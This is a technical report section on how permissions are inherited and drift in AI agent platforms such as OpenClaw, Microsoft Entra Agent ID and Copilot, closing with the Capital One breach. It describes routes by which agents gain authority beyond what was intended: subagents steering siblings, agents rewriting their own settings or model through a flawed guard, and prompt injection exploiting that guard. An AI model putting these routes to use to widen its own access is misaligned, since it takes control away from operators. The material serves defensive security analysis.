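Since version 2026.4.20, OpenClaw has filtered the bundled tools in a separate policy pass before merging them with the rest. The agent now receives (C ∩ P) ∪ (B ∩ P), which equals (C ∪ B) ∩ P, the same result as filtering both groups together. The new pass covers tool profiles, the model provider's profiles, the global, agent and group lists, tools reserved for the owner, sandbox lists and subagent lists.

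The equation holds only while both passes use the same P. A developer who later adds another type of policy has to add it to both passes, and a third source of tools would need its own pass. A single check when an agent calls a tool would cover every source, including any added later. With that check alone, the model might waste steps trying tools it cannot use, so a careful design would filter the list first and check again at the call.

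### Authority borrowed from the parent

OpenClaw agents can divide a job among subagents. A subagent that starts no others is called a leaf. The agent that started a subagent can stop it or steer it (give it new instructions while it runs). Steering affects permissions because the subagent carries out the new instructions with its own tools, under its own tool policy.

In OpenClaw versions up to 2026.3.8, leaf subagents had the tool for controlling subagents, even though they had no subagents of their own. OpenClaw checked a leaf's control requests against the authority of its parent. OSV's *GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff* (2026) notes that the only target this check ruled out was the leaf itself.

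For example, a coordinator might start two subagents, a reader that summarises documents inside a sandbox and a payer that can pay suppliers. The old check would let the reader control every other agent the coordinator had started, directly or through others, including the payer. It should have let the reader control only agents that the reader itself had started, directly or through others, and here there are none. Under the old check, the reader could use the payer to make any payment the payer could make, even though the reader's own tool list contained no payment tool.

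Here the child inherited authority that should have stayed with the parent, whereas in the sandbox case the child failed to inherit a restriction. OSV scores this fault 8.8 (high) and the sandbox fault 5.8 on the same scale. The higher score is reasonable because a leaf could use any permissions its siblings had.

Version 2026.3.11 contains two fixes. It removes the control tool from leaf subagents by default, and it rejects any request to steer or stop an agent that is not the caller's descendant. The second fix still applies if an administrator gives a leaf the tool back.

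Neither repair limits what a steered agent can do. A coordinator can still direct descendants whose permissions are broader than its own, because delegation requires it. Anyone reviewing the coordinator must therefore treat the payer's permissions as indirectly available to it. The new check also prevents siblings from managing each other directly, so any legitimate coordination between them must go through the parent.

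### Separate checks in every component

These three faults came from one product within about two months, and a wider study offers an explanation. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted 470 OpenClaw security advisories, dated 31 January to 15 April 2026, by the component where the fault occurred.

| Component | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
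| Gateway connections | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules for running commands | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plug-ins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text the model processes | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host operating system | 3 | 0.6% |
| Connection to the model provider | 2 | 0.4% |
| Communication between agents | 1 | 0.2% |

The number of inheritance errors among the 470 cannot be counted from the table, because it lists the component where each fault occurred and not the rule that failed to pass. The single advisory under communication between agents is a poor guide to that number too. The sandbox and steering advisories both appeared in March 2026 and both concern one agent's power over another, so at least one of them is presumably listed under another heading. The advisory on bundled tools came out on 25 April, after the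 study's period.

Suwansathit and colleagues found that, across all the components, OpenClaw enforced trust separately in each layer and at each call site, meaning each place in the code that needs an access decision. It had no single boundary that every request crossed.

In the case of the bundled tools, the repaired pass applies six groups of policies. With two sources of tools and separate enforcement, developers have to get twelve combinations right, and each new source adds six more. A shared boundary would need only six, however many sources there were. A missing check is also hard to spot in a code review because there is no faulty line to find. All three faults were of this kind. OpenClaw already had sandboxing, tool policies and a check on control requests, but in each case one route lacked the rule it needed.

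### Grants that pass on unseen

Microsoft Entra is the identity service behind Microsoft 365 and the Azure cloud. Its Agent ID system gives each AI agent its own identity, which an organisation creates from a template called a blueprint. One blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026). Instead of approving the same permission for each agent, an administrator can grant it once to the blueprint principal, which represents the blueprint inside the tenant, and let the agents inherit it.

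Microsoft divides control over inheritance between two people. The developer of the blueprint chooses which resource applications can pass permissions to agents. One example is Microsoft Graph, the programming interface for mail, files, calendars and other data. The tenant's administrator decides which permissions the blueprint principal actually holds. When an agent requests an access token, the digital pass that it presents to other services, Entra merges what the agent inherits with what it has received directly:

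E(child) = (G ∩ H) ∪ D

Here G is the set of permissions administrators have granted to the blueprint principal, H is the set the developer has made inheritable, and D is the set administrators have granted to this one agent. The formula covers only API permissions, but agents can also gain access in other ways, such as through directory roles.

Because the last step is a union, removing a permission from D has no effect if the agent also inherits it. An administrator may revoke a grant on the agent's own page and see it disappear, while the agent keeps the same access.

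#### Permissions that grow by themselves

Microsoft's *Configure inheritable permissions for agent identity blueprints* describes two settings developers can choose for each resource application, "all allowed" and "none". They can choose separately for delegated scopes, which let an agent act for a signed-in user, and application roles, which let it act as itself.

Semperis, an identity security company, points out that under the "all allowed" setting an agent inherits only the permissions an administrator has granted to the blueprint principal, not every permission the resource offers, as the name suggests. But the agent also inherits any permissions the administrator grants to the blueprint principal later.

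Suppose a company has 200 agents from one blueprint, all of which can read calendars. One agent needs to send mail for a new task. If the administrator adds that permission to the blueprint principal instead of the single agent, all 200 agents can send mail once they receive their next access tokens, including 199 that were not meant to. Any agents the company later creates from the blueprint will also be able to send mail.

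#### Microsoft's consent cases

Whether an agent inherits a permission also depends on how the administrator approved it. With static consent, the administrator approves a list that the developer declared in advance, which Microsoft calls required resource access. With dynamic consent, the administrator approves permissions listed in a separate request. Microsoft describes eight cases, which fit into four rows because advance visibility is the same under both forms of consent.

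| Developer declared the permission | Resource is inheritable | Agents inherit after static consent | Agents inherit after dynamic consent | Administrators see it in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | yes | no |
| no | no | no | no | no |

When the developer has declared the permission and made the resource inheritable, the agents get the access that the administrator sees. The agents inherit nothing if the developer has done neither.

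Agents can also receive too little access when a developer declares a permission for a resource that is not inheritable. The administrator sees and approves the permission, but no agent inherits it, so somebody has to grant it to each agent directly. Microsoft recommends this arrangement for an agent that performs privileged operations, so that each installation requires a fresh decision. If the developer merely forgot to make the resource inheritable, however, the agents will fail at their work and the list of approved permissions will not show why.

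Unintended permissions are most likely when a permission is undeclared but its resource is inheritable. Dynamic consent passes such a permission to every agent created from the blueprint, while static consent does not pass it on. The administrator who approves the request sees the permission, because the request has to name it, but a colleague who later relies on the declared list will not find it.

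A developer may deliberately leave the declared list of permissions empty or nearly empty and make the relevant resources inheritable. Microsoft gives the example of a help-desk agent whose optional features, such as creating incident records, need permissions only if a customer turns them on. With this setup, an administrator can approve a feature once for all deployments. That saves work when every deployment should have the feature, but it gives too much access when only one should.

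#### Whether anyone can see the result

Microsoft warns that inherited permissions appear only in the contents of the token, not on the agent in the Entra admin centre or through Microsoft Graph. Datadog Security Labs also reported in June 2026 that inherited scopes are not visible on the agents that have them. Compass Security, a security-testing firm, found the same when it listed an agent's properties, and concluded that an auditor has to read both the blueprint's settings and the grants on the blueprint principal. In the formula's terms, the agent's page shows D but not G or H.

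Semperis found two new fields in the beta version of Microsoft Graph that list an agent's inherited roles and inherited delegated grants. The stable version, 1.0, lacked both. Semperis saw the difference when it set up inheritance on a blueprint and queried one of its agents through both versions. An audit tool built on the stable version can therefore report that an agent has few permissions when it has inherited many.

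Administrators can also inspect the parent with a Microsoft command-line tool that lists the delegated scopes and application roles granted to a blueprint principal. This shows G, but an auditor still needs H and D to work out what a particular agent can do.

#### Narrower inheritance and its limits

The direct remedy is to replace "all allowed" with an explicit list of permissions that agents may inherit. A later grant then stays with the blueprint principal until somebody adds it to the list. Microsoft recommends starting with a list of only the essential scopes, and allows up to 40 per resource application.

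However, Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether the option exists. The guide to configuring inheritance offers only "all allowed" and "none". The two guides also give different limits on how many resource applications a blueprint may cover (10 and 60), so at least one is probably out of date. Semperis found the explicit list only in the beta documentation, and only for delegated scopes, although its tests showed that the option also worked for application roles. A company that wants the narrower setting may therefore have to depend on an interface that Microsoft could still change.

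Regular review is the other remedy. Microsoft advises administrators to remove unused permissions from both the blueprint principal and the inheritable list. Either removal stops the inheritance, since an agent inherits only permissions in both places (G ∩ H). But a grant left on the blueprint principal becomes active again if a developer later makes its resource inheritable, just as a grant above an AWS ceiling takes effect when somebody raises the ceiling.

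Microsoft has begun to automate this review. In November 2026 it previewed Dynamic Permissions, an Entra feature meant to detect and remove excessive agent access. Bradley (2026), in *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*, found that the feature did not support many resource types and that some applications returned "Unable to check". An empty list of findings is therefore weak evidence that agents have no excess access.

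The number of blueprints to review may also rise. Microsoft planned to let any user create one from early November 2026, without an administrative role, unless an administrator turned the setting off (Redmond, 2026, *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints*). A new blueprint grants nothing until an administrator consents to its permissions, but each one adds a parent whose settings someone has to check.

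### A tenant-wide block that misses some agents

An administrator who turns agents off for a whole tenant may not stop every agent. The result depends on what the product counts as an agent and which routes to an agent the software checks.

Microsoft has confirmed one exception, covering Researcher and Analyst, two assistants in its AI service for office work, Microsoft 365 Copilot. *MC1185442* (2025), a notice to administrators, announced that from 15 December 2025 both would stay available to everyone with a Copilot licence, even where an organisation had disabled agents for some or all users. For those users, the assistants would disappear from the navigation menu but remain accessible through the tools in Copilot's chat. Microsoft said that the two belong to the core product and that customers had asked for uninterrupted access.

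This is an inheritance error only if the organisation wanted Researcher and Analyst off. The software does what the notice describes, but an administrator who set the switch before December and missed the notice would misunderstand what the switch covers. Administrators can still block each of the two assistants separately.

Entra has a similar documented gap. Its Conditional Access policies can stop all agent identities in a tenant from obtaining tokens, but Microsoft states that the policies do not apply when a blueprint obtains a token to create new agents. Compass Security found that blueprint principals always had permission to create agents, even when neither the portal nor Microsoft Graph showed it. A tenant that has blocked all its agents can therefore still accumulate new ones. These agents cannot reach any resource while the block is in place, but once somebody lifts it, they have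 whatever their blueprint passes on.

The evidence for an outright failure of a Copilot block is much weaker. Digital Watch's *Copilot policy flaw allows unauthorized access to AI agents* reports that some agents could still be installed after administrators had set a policy that no user should have access to agents. It names no administrator and does not quote Microsoft. NCC-CSIRT's *Microsoft Copilot Agent Policy Let Any Users Access AI Agents*, a short alert, credits Cybersecurity News and links the problem to 107 Copilot agents that Microsoft released in May 2025.

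A different version circulated in September 2025. According to *Microsoft Copilot Agent Policy Flaw*, on joshuaberkowitz.us, administrators' restrictions applied to the interfaces for managing agents but not to Microsoft Graph, so ordinary users could still reach the agents through Graph. If so, Copilot, like OpenClaw, enforced a policy on one route but not on another. The article says that Microsoft verified the flaw, patched it by August 2025 and notified customers, but it does not give the notice's number and cites only another news site, GBHackers. Certera's *Critical Vulnerability in M365 Copilot*, a vendor's blog post, repeats the story and credits Microsoft engineers with the discovery.

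These accounts differ on which policy failed, and only the later one includes a patch by Microsoft. They may describe two faults or one fault that changed in the retelling. Neither is backed by a Microsoft notice or a named researcher, so both are leads to check. Microsoft's own notice supports only the December 2025 exception and does not mention a failed policy, so it does not confirm the earlier reports.

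Digital Watch reported that the workaround was to disable each agent with its own command. This replaces one tenant-wide rule with a rule for every agent, so 107 agents would need 107 commands, and any agent Microsoft added later would stay available until somebody noticed it. Automation would help, but according to *The sad state of governance APIs for Copilot and Agent 365*, on michev.info, administrators who want to manage Copilot agents in bulk still have to use beta interfaces that Microsoft does not support.

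## Configuration drift: when permissions change over time

Configuration drift is the growing gap between the permissions in force and those that people declared or intended. It can happen without anybody changing a setting. For example, blocking Copilot agents one by one works only until Microsoft releases another.

Let F be the files in which an organisation declares its policy layers, and L the live settings that the running system uses. Let W be everything outside the settings that affects the result, such as which tools exist, the product's defaults and any policies that a provider maintains. The effective permissions E depend on L and W, and drift matters when E moves away from the intended access I. It takes three forms:

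- The live settings depart from the files. L changes without F, or F changes without L.
- The files stay in force after the need has gone. I shrinks while F, L and W stay the same.
- The text stays the same but its effect changes. W changes while F, L and I stay the same.

Suppose the company that runs invoice-bot combines its three files by the union rule. The agent then starts with exactly the intended access, {read, search, pay}, but each form of drift can make that access wrong in a different way.

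*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) concerns a different problem with a similar name, in which an agent oversteps its authority during a task through a series of steps that each look reasonable. In configuration drift, the agent's permissions change, even if its conduct does not.

### Live settings that depart from the files

The night before a payment deadline, invoice-bot cannot read a batch of scanned invoices. An engineer uses the live console to remove the global deny on exec so the developer's conversion script can run. The invoices go out on time, but nobody updates the file. Invoice-bot's live permissions are now {read, search, pay, exec}, while the file still contains the deny. Every other agent whose own layer allows exec has gained it too.

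Engineers have good reasons to bypass infrastructure-as-code files. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes three common cases, based on interviews with a major cloud provider. Engineers make changes directly during an incident because a command is faster, while tuning performance because they want to try many values, and while debugging because they need temporary logs or dashboards. Drift occurs when nobody copies the change back into the files.

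The gap can also open when somebody edits the file and the edit never takes effect. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) notes that bugs in deployment software can apply permissions to only some of the services that should receive them. Edits can also fail to take effect in OpenClaw. According to OpenClaw's *Config hot reload*, the gateway watches its settings file and applies valid edits while running. If an edit is invalid, the gateway leaves it in the file but keeps using the last valid settings.

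If invoice-bot ran on OpenClaw, the security team might remove its pay permission but leave a stray bracket in the file. OpenClaw would then skip the reload, and invoice-bot could still pay suppliers even though the file no longer showed the permission. OpenClaw logs the skipped reload. When a valid change is waiting to take effect, it also reports a hash (a short fingerprint) of the settings in use, which differs from the hash of the saved file. These signals help only if somebody checks them after each edit.

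### Grants that outlive their purpose

In the second form, the company moves supplier payments to a new agent and keeps invoice-bot to answer questions about old invoices. The intended access shrinks to {read, search}, but nobody removes pay from the finance department's file or the agent's own, so the files and the live settings still match but are both out of date.

Research on agents has paid little attention to revoking permissions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state between tasks, found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with authority. Those works offered ways to grant and check permissions, but almost none to revoke them while an agent runs or make them expire. Permissions reset when an agent starts afresh for each task, but a long-running agent can keep a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed.

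Old exceptions accumulate partly because of how people repair blocked access. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (Xu et al., 2017) examined 486 real cases and found that many of the security faults came from trial and error, in which an administrator loosened settings until the complaint went away. The study attributes much of this to poor feedback, since many programs refuse a request without giving enough information to find the rule responsible. *Towards Continuous Access Control Validation and Forensics* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2019) cites the study's finding that 38.1% of the changes granted too much access and created a vulnerability.

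If each repair independently carried the same 38.1% risk of granting too much access, the chance that at least one of five repairs did so would be 1 − 0.619⁵, or about 91%. This calculation is crude, and the cases predate AI agents, but the risk plausibly accumulates over an agent's life. People complain only about blocked access, so repairs keep shrinking I − E while E − I grows.

Better feedback should help limit drift. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* describes a command that shows an agent's effective sandbox settings and tool lists, and whether each list came from the agent, the global layer or a built-in default. The command also shows which settings would lift certain restrictions. An administrator can then change one rule instead of guessing, although lifting the restriction is still the quickest way to resolve a complaint.

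### The same text with a new effect

Suppose the finance department had written pay* instead of pay in its file. The asterisk matches any ending, but when the department wrote the rule, the payment system had only one matching action. An update then adds payroll, and invoice-bot can pay salaries, even though no one has edited a file, the live settings match the files, and the company's intentions haven't changed.

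A provider can cause the same kind of change by editing a policy that it maintains for its customers, as AWS did in 2021 with a managed policy for its support service. A product's defaults can change as well. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, an agent with the message tool can by default send messages from one chat service to another, and upgrades apply this default wherever the setting is missing. An explicit "false" still blocks such messages. An administrator who had left the setting out, relying on a stricter default, would get the looser behaviour after an upgrade.

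Omitting defaults makes a settings file shorter, but its meaning then depends on the software version. When OpenClaw saves a partial edit, it leaves unchanged defaults out of the file but records any value the edit explicitly supplies, even one equal to the current default. Administrators can therefore guard against changes to defaults by explicitly setting every one they rely on for security.

#### A protected list that fell behind

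OpenClaw's own defences drifted in this way. Its gateway tool let an agent change the gateway's settings, and a guard was meant to stop the agent from changing those that only the human operator should control. The guard used a hand-maintained list of protected settings. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), filed as GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr, records that the list did not keep up as the product gained new settings.

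An agent can write any setting that is not on the guard's list of protected settings. When a new version adds settings and nobody updates the list, the agent can write all of the new ones too. The guard's code and list are unchanged, but it protects a smaller share of the product's settings with each such release.

The agent could change settings that affected how commands ran, how the gateway used the network, where it forwarded credentials and the operator's own controls. An attacker could exploit this through prompt injection if the agent had access to the gateway tool, which OpenClaw reserves for the owner. The changes could survive a restart because the agent wrote them to the settings file. The GitHub Advisory Database rates the fault as high severity even though access to the tool is restricted, because OpenClaw's security model treats the AI model as untrusted and the guard on these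 settings was the boundary between the model and the operator.

The developers had already tried to repair the set of protected settings. An earlier entry, GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026; GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc), covers gaps that included sandbox policy, plug-ins, connections to outside tools and file system protection. Version 2026.4.20 added these to the set and extended the guard to per-agent overrides and to edits of single entries in a list.

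That extension matters because the same setting can exist in several policy layers. If a guard protects only OpenClaw's global sandbox setting, the agent can still write "off" in its own entry, which takes precedence. A manually maintained list therefore has to cover every sensitive setting at every level where it can appear, and every form an edit can take.

The longer list was still incomplete, because the later fault affected all versions before 2026.4.23. In that version the developers replaced the list of protected settings with a list of permitted ones, and agents cannot change any setting that is not on it. If A is the permitted list, an agent can write only S ∩ A, which stays within A even when the product gains new settings. This is default deny applied to settings instead of tools. If developers forget to update A, an agent loses access to a harmless setting and someone reports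 the problem.

The permitted list contained a few settings that control prompts, models, and whether the agent responds only when mentioned. Even these may need care, because an agent that can change its own model might escape OpenClaw's provider-specific tool restrictions. The risk depends on which model settings the list covers and whether the operator uses such restrictions.

### Agents that write their own settings

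An agent with control over its settings can have far more access than its current permissions indicate. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the states into which the agent can bring its settings. Its potential permissions are

E(q₁) ∪ E(q₂) ∪ …

If invoice-bot can remove the deny on exec, either itself or by asking another agent to, a reviewer should count exec among its permissions even while the deny is in place.

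OpenClaw later removed the write action from the gateway tool. Agents now request lasting changes to settings through a separate delegation tool, which translates each request into one of a fixed set of operations. OpenClaw requires human approval for these changes when the agent runs with restricted permissions. Under Full Access, which can be the default, agents can still make permitted changes without human approval.

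Judging from the documentation, an agent that runs commands directly on the host could also change its permissions by editing the settings file with an ordinary text command. The file sits in the owner's home directory, and the gateway applies any edit it detects there if the file is valid. That check would not necessarily stop a valid but unwanted permission. A rule about the gateway tool cannot prevent such an edit, but a sandbox or a separate operating system account can, by keeping the file out of the agent's reach.

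Edits by agents also weaken the usual test for drift, because F and L still agree after an agent changes the file and the gateway applies it. An organisation would notice the change only by comparing the file with an earlier copy that the agent could not alter.

### Detecting drift

Administrators can look for drift by comparing the policy files with the live settings, comparing the agent's permissions on two dates, or studying the record of requests, but no single method detects all drift.

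| Method | Live settings depart from files | Need has gone | Same text, new effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare files with live settings | finds changes to listed items | misses it | misses it |
| Compare effects at two dates | finds it | misses it | finds it |
| Read logs | finds it after a relevant request | suggests unused grants | finds it after a relevant request |

#### Comparing files

Infrastructure-as-code tools, which describe servers and permissions in text files, already make the first comparison. Terraform, the most widely used, checks the live state of the resources it manages and proposes changes that would restore the declared state. If an engineer loosens the permissions of a role that Terraform manages, the next check shows the difference. But Terraform cannot discover resources created outside it, as Yang, Guan and colleagues point out. Someone can therefore create a role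 with broad permissions outside Terraform, and its checks will still pass.

Finding a difference also doesn't show which version is correct. Restoring the files would remove the emergency exec permission from invoice-bot, as the security team would want, but it could also undo a repair that keeps a service running.

Yang, Guan and colleagues built NSync, an AI system that works in the opposite direction, writing live changes back into the files. It reads the cloud provider's log of API calls, which covers changes from consoles and scripts as well as from Terraform. A language model infers what the engineer was trying to do, and an agent then edits the files to match. In tests on 372 drift scenarios in five real Terraform projects, NSync produced a correct edit on the first attempt in 80% of cases, compared with 49% for an off-the-shelf Claude agent. With three attempts and lessons from earlier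 runs, at least one edit was correct in 97% of cases, compared with 71% for the Claude agent.

NSync treats the live change as valid, which can make matters worse for permissions. If it copied the emergency change into the global file, F and L would agree again and the warning would disappear, but exec would remain an unintended permission, so E − I would be no smaller. Someone who knows the intended access should approve each permission that such a system writes back.

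AI agents can also look for drift. *RIVA* presents a system in which one agent chooses a property to verify and another devises commands to check it. The first agent needs results from two different checks before it can reach a conclusion, because a single tool might fail silently. Abuzakuk and colleagues simulated such a failure by making a monitoring tool return an empty result, which an agent can easily mistake for a sign that the system is healthy.

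Abuzakuk and colleagues compared RIVA with an ordinary single agent on a benchmark of cloud faults. RIVA raised average accuracy from 28.0% to 43.8% when the tools worked, and from 27.3% to 50.0% when one was broken. RIVA unexpectedly did better with a broken tool, but chance may explain some of the difference because each task ran only five times. The benchmark covers cloud faults in general, so the figures do not directly measure how well agents find permission drift. The model, gpt-oss-120b, is also well behind current ones, but the danger of an empty result applies to any permission audit.

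#### Comparing effects

A file comparison can show every changed line, but the reader still has to work out what the changes do. OpenClaw's documentation has a good test case, an example of moving from a single-agent setup to one that names each agent.

The "before" file sets the global sandbox mode to "non-main" and gives sandboxed sessions four tools: read, write, apply_patch (which edits files) and exec. The "after" file omits the global mode and the tool list, and creates an agent called main with its sandbox "off". The change looks like a new format for the same policy, especially since "non-main" seems to mean every agent except main.

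According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, however, "non-main" refers to sessions, not agents. The owner's ordinary chat is the main session. Group chats have their own session names, so they count as non-main and run in a sandbox even when the main agent handles them. If an agent's mode is "off", none of its sessions run in a sandbox.

| Session of the main agent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's ordinary chat | runs on the host | runs on the host |
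| Group chat | runs in a container with four tools | runs on the host without the four-tool limit |

On this reading of the documentation, the "after" file loosens the sandbox for group sessions, though confirming this would require running both files. The old tool list included exec, so the agent could already run programs for a group, but only inside a container that has no network connection by default. Under the new file, exec runs on the owner's machine, and anyone in the group who can steer the agent gains that access too. Owners who never connect the agent to a group chat are unaffected. Setting the new main agent's mode to "non-main" and keeping the tool list should preserve the old behaviour.

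A comparison of effects would have caught the change by checking where exec runs for the owner and for a group under each file. But this method covers only the cases the tester chooses, and a tester who tried only the owner's chat would find no difference between the files. A solver can avoid this gap by proving whether any request has a different result under two versions of a policy.

The method cannot find grants that are no longer needed. When finance stops using invoice-bot for payments, the agent's effective permissions stay the same, so the comparison correctly reports no change. Organisations also have to rerun the comparison whenever W changes, such as after a software update or when a tool gains an action. Those that run it only when somebody edits a policy will miss the third form of drift.

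#### Reading logs

Xiang and colleagues built P-DIFF, a tool that infers permissions from access logs rather than from the configuration files. They chose logs because a single request may pass through a web server, an application and a database, each with its own rules and often its own administrators. The outermost component's log records the final decision. Most logs also record who made the request, what it concerned, which action it involved and whether the system allowed it.

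P-DIFF organises these records into a decision tree, which sorts requests by questions such as "Is this file in the project folder?" It gives each group of requests a history of allow or deny answers, rather than the single answer an ordinary decision tree would give, so it can represent a rule that changed on a certain date.

It is hard to tell a changed rule from two separate rules. Suppose the log shows a denied request for page 1, an allowed request for page 2, and then the same pair again. Treating both pages as one group would imply that the rule changed three times, while giving each page its own rule requires no changes. P-DIFF favors splits that reduce the number of changes, so it infers a separate rule for each page. When a later request gets an unexpected result, P-DIFF reports a possible policy change and prompts an administrator to check whether it was intended.

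The researchers tested P-DIFF on logs from five systems. It learned from the first 70% of the period each log covered and looked for policy changes in the rest. It found 93 of 99 changes and raised 12 false alarms. The only real policy changes in the test were in the Wikipedia data, where P-DIFF found all 25 with no false alarms. The researchers had no record of past changes for the other four systems, so they inserted random ones and edited the logged access results to match. P-DIFF found 68 of these 74 changes and raised all 12 false alarms on these systems. The Wikipedia result is encouraging, but it comes from one site with an unusually large log of 369 million requests in two weeks.

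P-DIFF mostly missed changes to resources that people rarely accessed. This is a serious limitation for agents, whose most dangerous permissions may be ones they seldom or never use. If invoice-bot gains exec in March and first runs a program in August, the log contains no sign of the change until August, which is too late to prevent the first misuse.

Tool filtering makes drift harder to detect from logs. OpenClaw removes forbidden tools from the list before the model sees it, so a well-behaved agent never requests them and the log contains no denials. When a forbidden tool later becomes available, P-DIFF would have no earlier "deny" to compare with the new "allow". Logging the tools offered to the model in each run would solve much of this problem, because a new tool would appear in the log before the agent used it.

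Logs are more useful for finding grants that nobody needs. D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, used logged requests to generate tighter policies, then checked that these policies also allowed logged requests they had held back. If invoice-bot made no payments for three months, its log would suggest removing the pay permission. But an agent that closes the accounts once a year would look just as idle for eleven months, so somebody who knows the work has to decide which unused grants to remove.

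### Permissions that expire

An organisation can set permissions to expire automatically instead of searching for old ones. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that agents receive access to sensitive systems only when they need it and only for the duration of the task. An agent that delegates part of its task to another would pass on only the permissions that part requires.

The agent still needs a way to ask for its first permission. Surapani and colleagues recommend separating an agent's identity from its authority to act. Invoice-bot would hold a lasting credential that proves only its identity. When it needs to pay a supplier, a separate service would check the user, the policy and the proposed payment, then issue a permission for that payment.

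Expiry works best against the second form of drift. If each grant lasts at most one hour, no grant can remain active for more than an hour after it is needed, even if everyone forgets about it. Expiry also limits the first form when the emergency change is a temporary grant, but not when an engineer removes a deny from the global layer. It does least against the third form, because a one-hour grant of pay* still includes payroll.

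*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* measures how much limiting agents' permissions to those predicted for each task reduces their exposure. Its author wrote a policy for an invented company with six departments and used 600 sample tasks, each labelled with the permissions it needed out of a possible 15. A small language model predicted each task's permissions from its description. The paper weights permissions from 1 to 3 by risk and compares the weighted exposure with that of an agent holding all 15. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the exposure. Applying both the department and task limits removed 84.4%.

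The second figure somewhat overstates the system's performance, because it counts the removal of needed permissions as well as unneeded ones. A system that refused everything would score 100%. In the same tests, 21% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed, more than twice the 10% limit the author had set in advance for practical use. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, reduced this to 11% but granted more excess access. Both models are old, and newer ones may predict better.

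Money is a smaller obstacle. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) tested a system that uses a language model to derive the permissible actions from each task, at a cost of $0.002 to $0.038 per task. This cost applies separately to each server involved in a task, because a server cannot rely on the agent's report of what the task permits. If Cisco's 90,000 personal agents each performed ten tasks a day and each task involved three servers, this would cost $5,400 to $102,600 a day.

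At the same volume, a 21% failure rate would leave 189,000 tasks a day without a permission they needed. People would have to approve the missing permissions, or the tasks would fail. Xu and colleagues found that administrators in this situation loosened rules by trial and error. A tired user may also choose "always allow", which in Claude Code creates a lasting rule. Temporary grants that are too narrow can therefore bring back the permanent exceptions they were supposed to replace.

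A selective approach seems more practical. Invoice-bot could keep the read and search permissions permanently, since it needs them for nearly every task, and receive the pay permission only for an approved batch of invoices. Manually added exceptions could have an end date, which requires no prediction. The company would then face extra refusals only for the few permissions whose misuse would do serious damage.

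The predictor needs maintenance too. According to the paper, when an outside company updates the model behind it, the balance between granting too much and too little can shift without the customer's knowledge. This is the third form of drift, and it affects the predictor that was meant to prevent the second. A company can avoid it by running its own fixed model, but the one in the paper has a separate output for each of the 15 permissions, so it would need retraining whenever the agents gained a new kind of tool.

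## What cloud and agent incidents show

Companies were giving programs layered permissions on cloud platforms long before they ran AI agents there, so some well-documented cases of unintended access involve no agent. Four questions apply to each case: which policy layer held the fault, whether the fault was an inheritance error or drift, what harm followed, and whether an analyst could have found the fault from the policies alone.

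"From the policies alone" means that the analyst has every relevant policy but no activity logs and no warning of an attack. In principle, the analyst can work out the effective permissions E from these policies. To call part of E unintended, the analyst also has to know the intended access I, which the company may never have written down. Some grants are broad enough to question without a record of I, such as one that lets a bank's firewall read every file the bank stores.

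### An over-broad role at Capital One

In 2019 an intruder stole the personal information of more than 100 million people from Capital One, a US bank that kept its data on AWS. She got in through a web application firewall, a program that filters incoming web traffic. Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) explains that a mistake in the firewall's settings let her use it to relay requests to AWS's metadata service, which issues temporary credentials to cloud servers. The credentials she obtained carried the permissions of the firewall's role, which could list and read all the files in any storage bucket (AWS's term for a container of files).

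The theft therefore required both firewall settings that let the intruder act as the firewall and a role that gave the firewall too much access. If the role had allowed the firewall to read only one bucket of its own logs, she could have taken only those logs. Prompt injection similarly lets an attacker act through an agent, and the agent's permissions determine how much the attacker can gain.

Much of the evidence about the role comes from AWS, which had a stake in the matter. CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services* reports that Stephen Schmidt, then AWS's chief security officer, wrote to Senator Ron Wyden in August 2019 that the attack began with the firewall's misconfiguration. Schmidt added that permissions set by Capital One, which were "likely broader than intended", had made it worse. This account attributed both faults to the customer. In *Wyden and Warren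 to FTC*, a statement from Wyden's office, Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that Amazon shared responsibility because it had failed to protect its services against server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on their behalf. Their argument concerns how the intruder obtained the credentials, not whether those credentials should have given access to every bucket.

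The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates Capital One, fined the bank $80 million in August 2020. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) lists poor risk assessment before the move to the cloud, weak network controls, inadequate protection against data loss and poor handling of alerts. It does not mention the role's permissions. The public evidence that the role was too broad therefore comes from Schmidt's letter and press reports, which agree with each other.

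Neither Schmidt nor Krebs explains how the role came to have such wide access, so the fault is hard to classify. Someone may have granted too much at the start. But a grant that covers any bucket also drifts, because every bucket the bank adds enters E without anyone editing the role. Even if the grant was harmless at first, it would have become more dangerous as the bank moved more data to the cloud.

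According to *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*, a 2022 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Washington, the intruder used a tool to scan AWS accounts for misconfigurations and took data from more than 30 organisations she found this way, including Capital One. Capital One paid $190 million to settle customers' lawsuits, in addition to the fine. The bank said the government believed it had recovered the data and had found no evidence of fraud.

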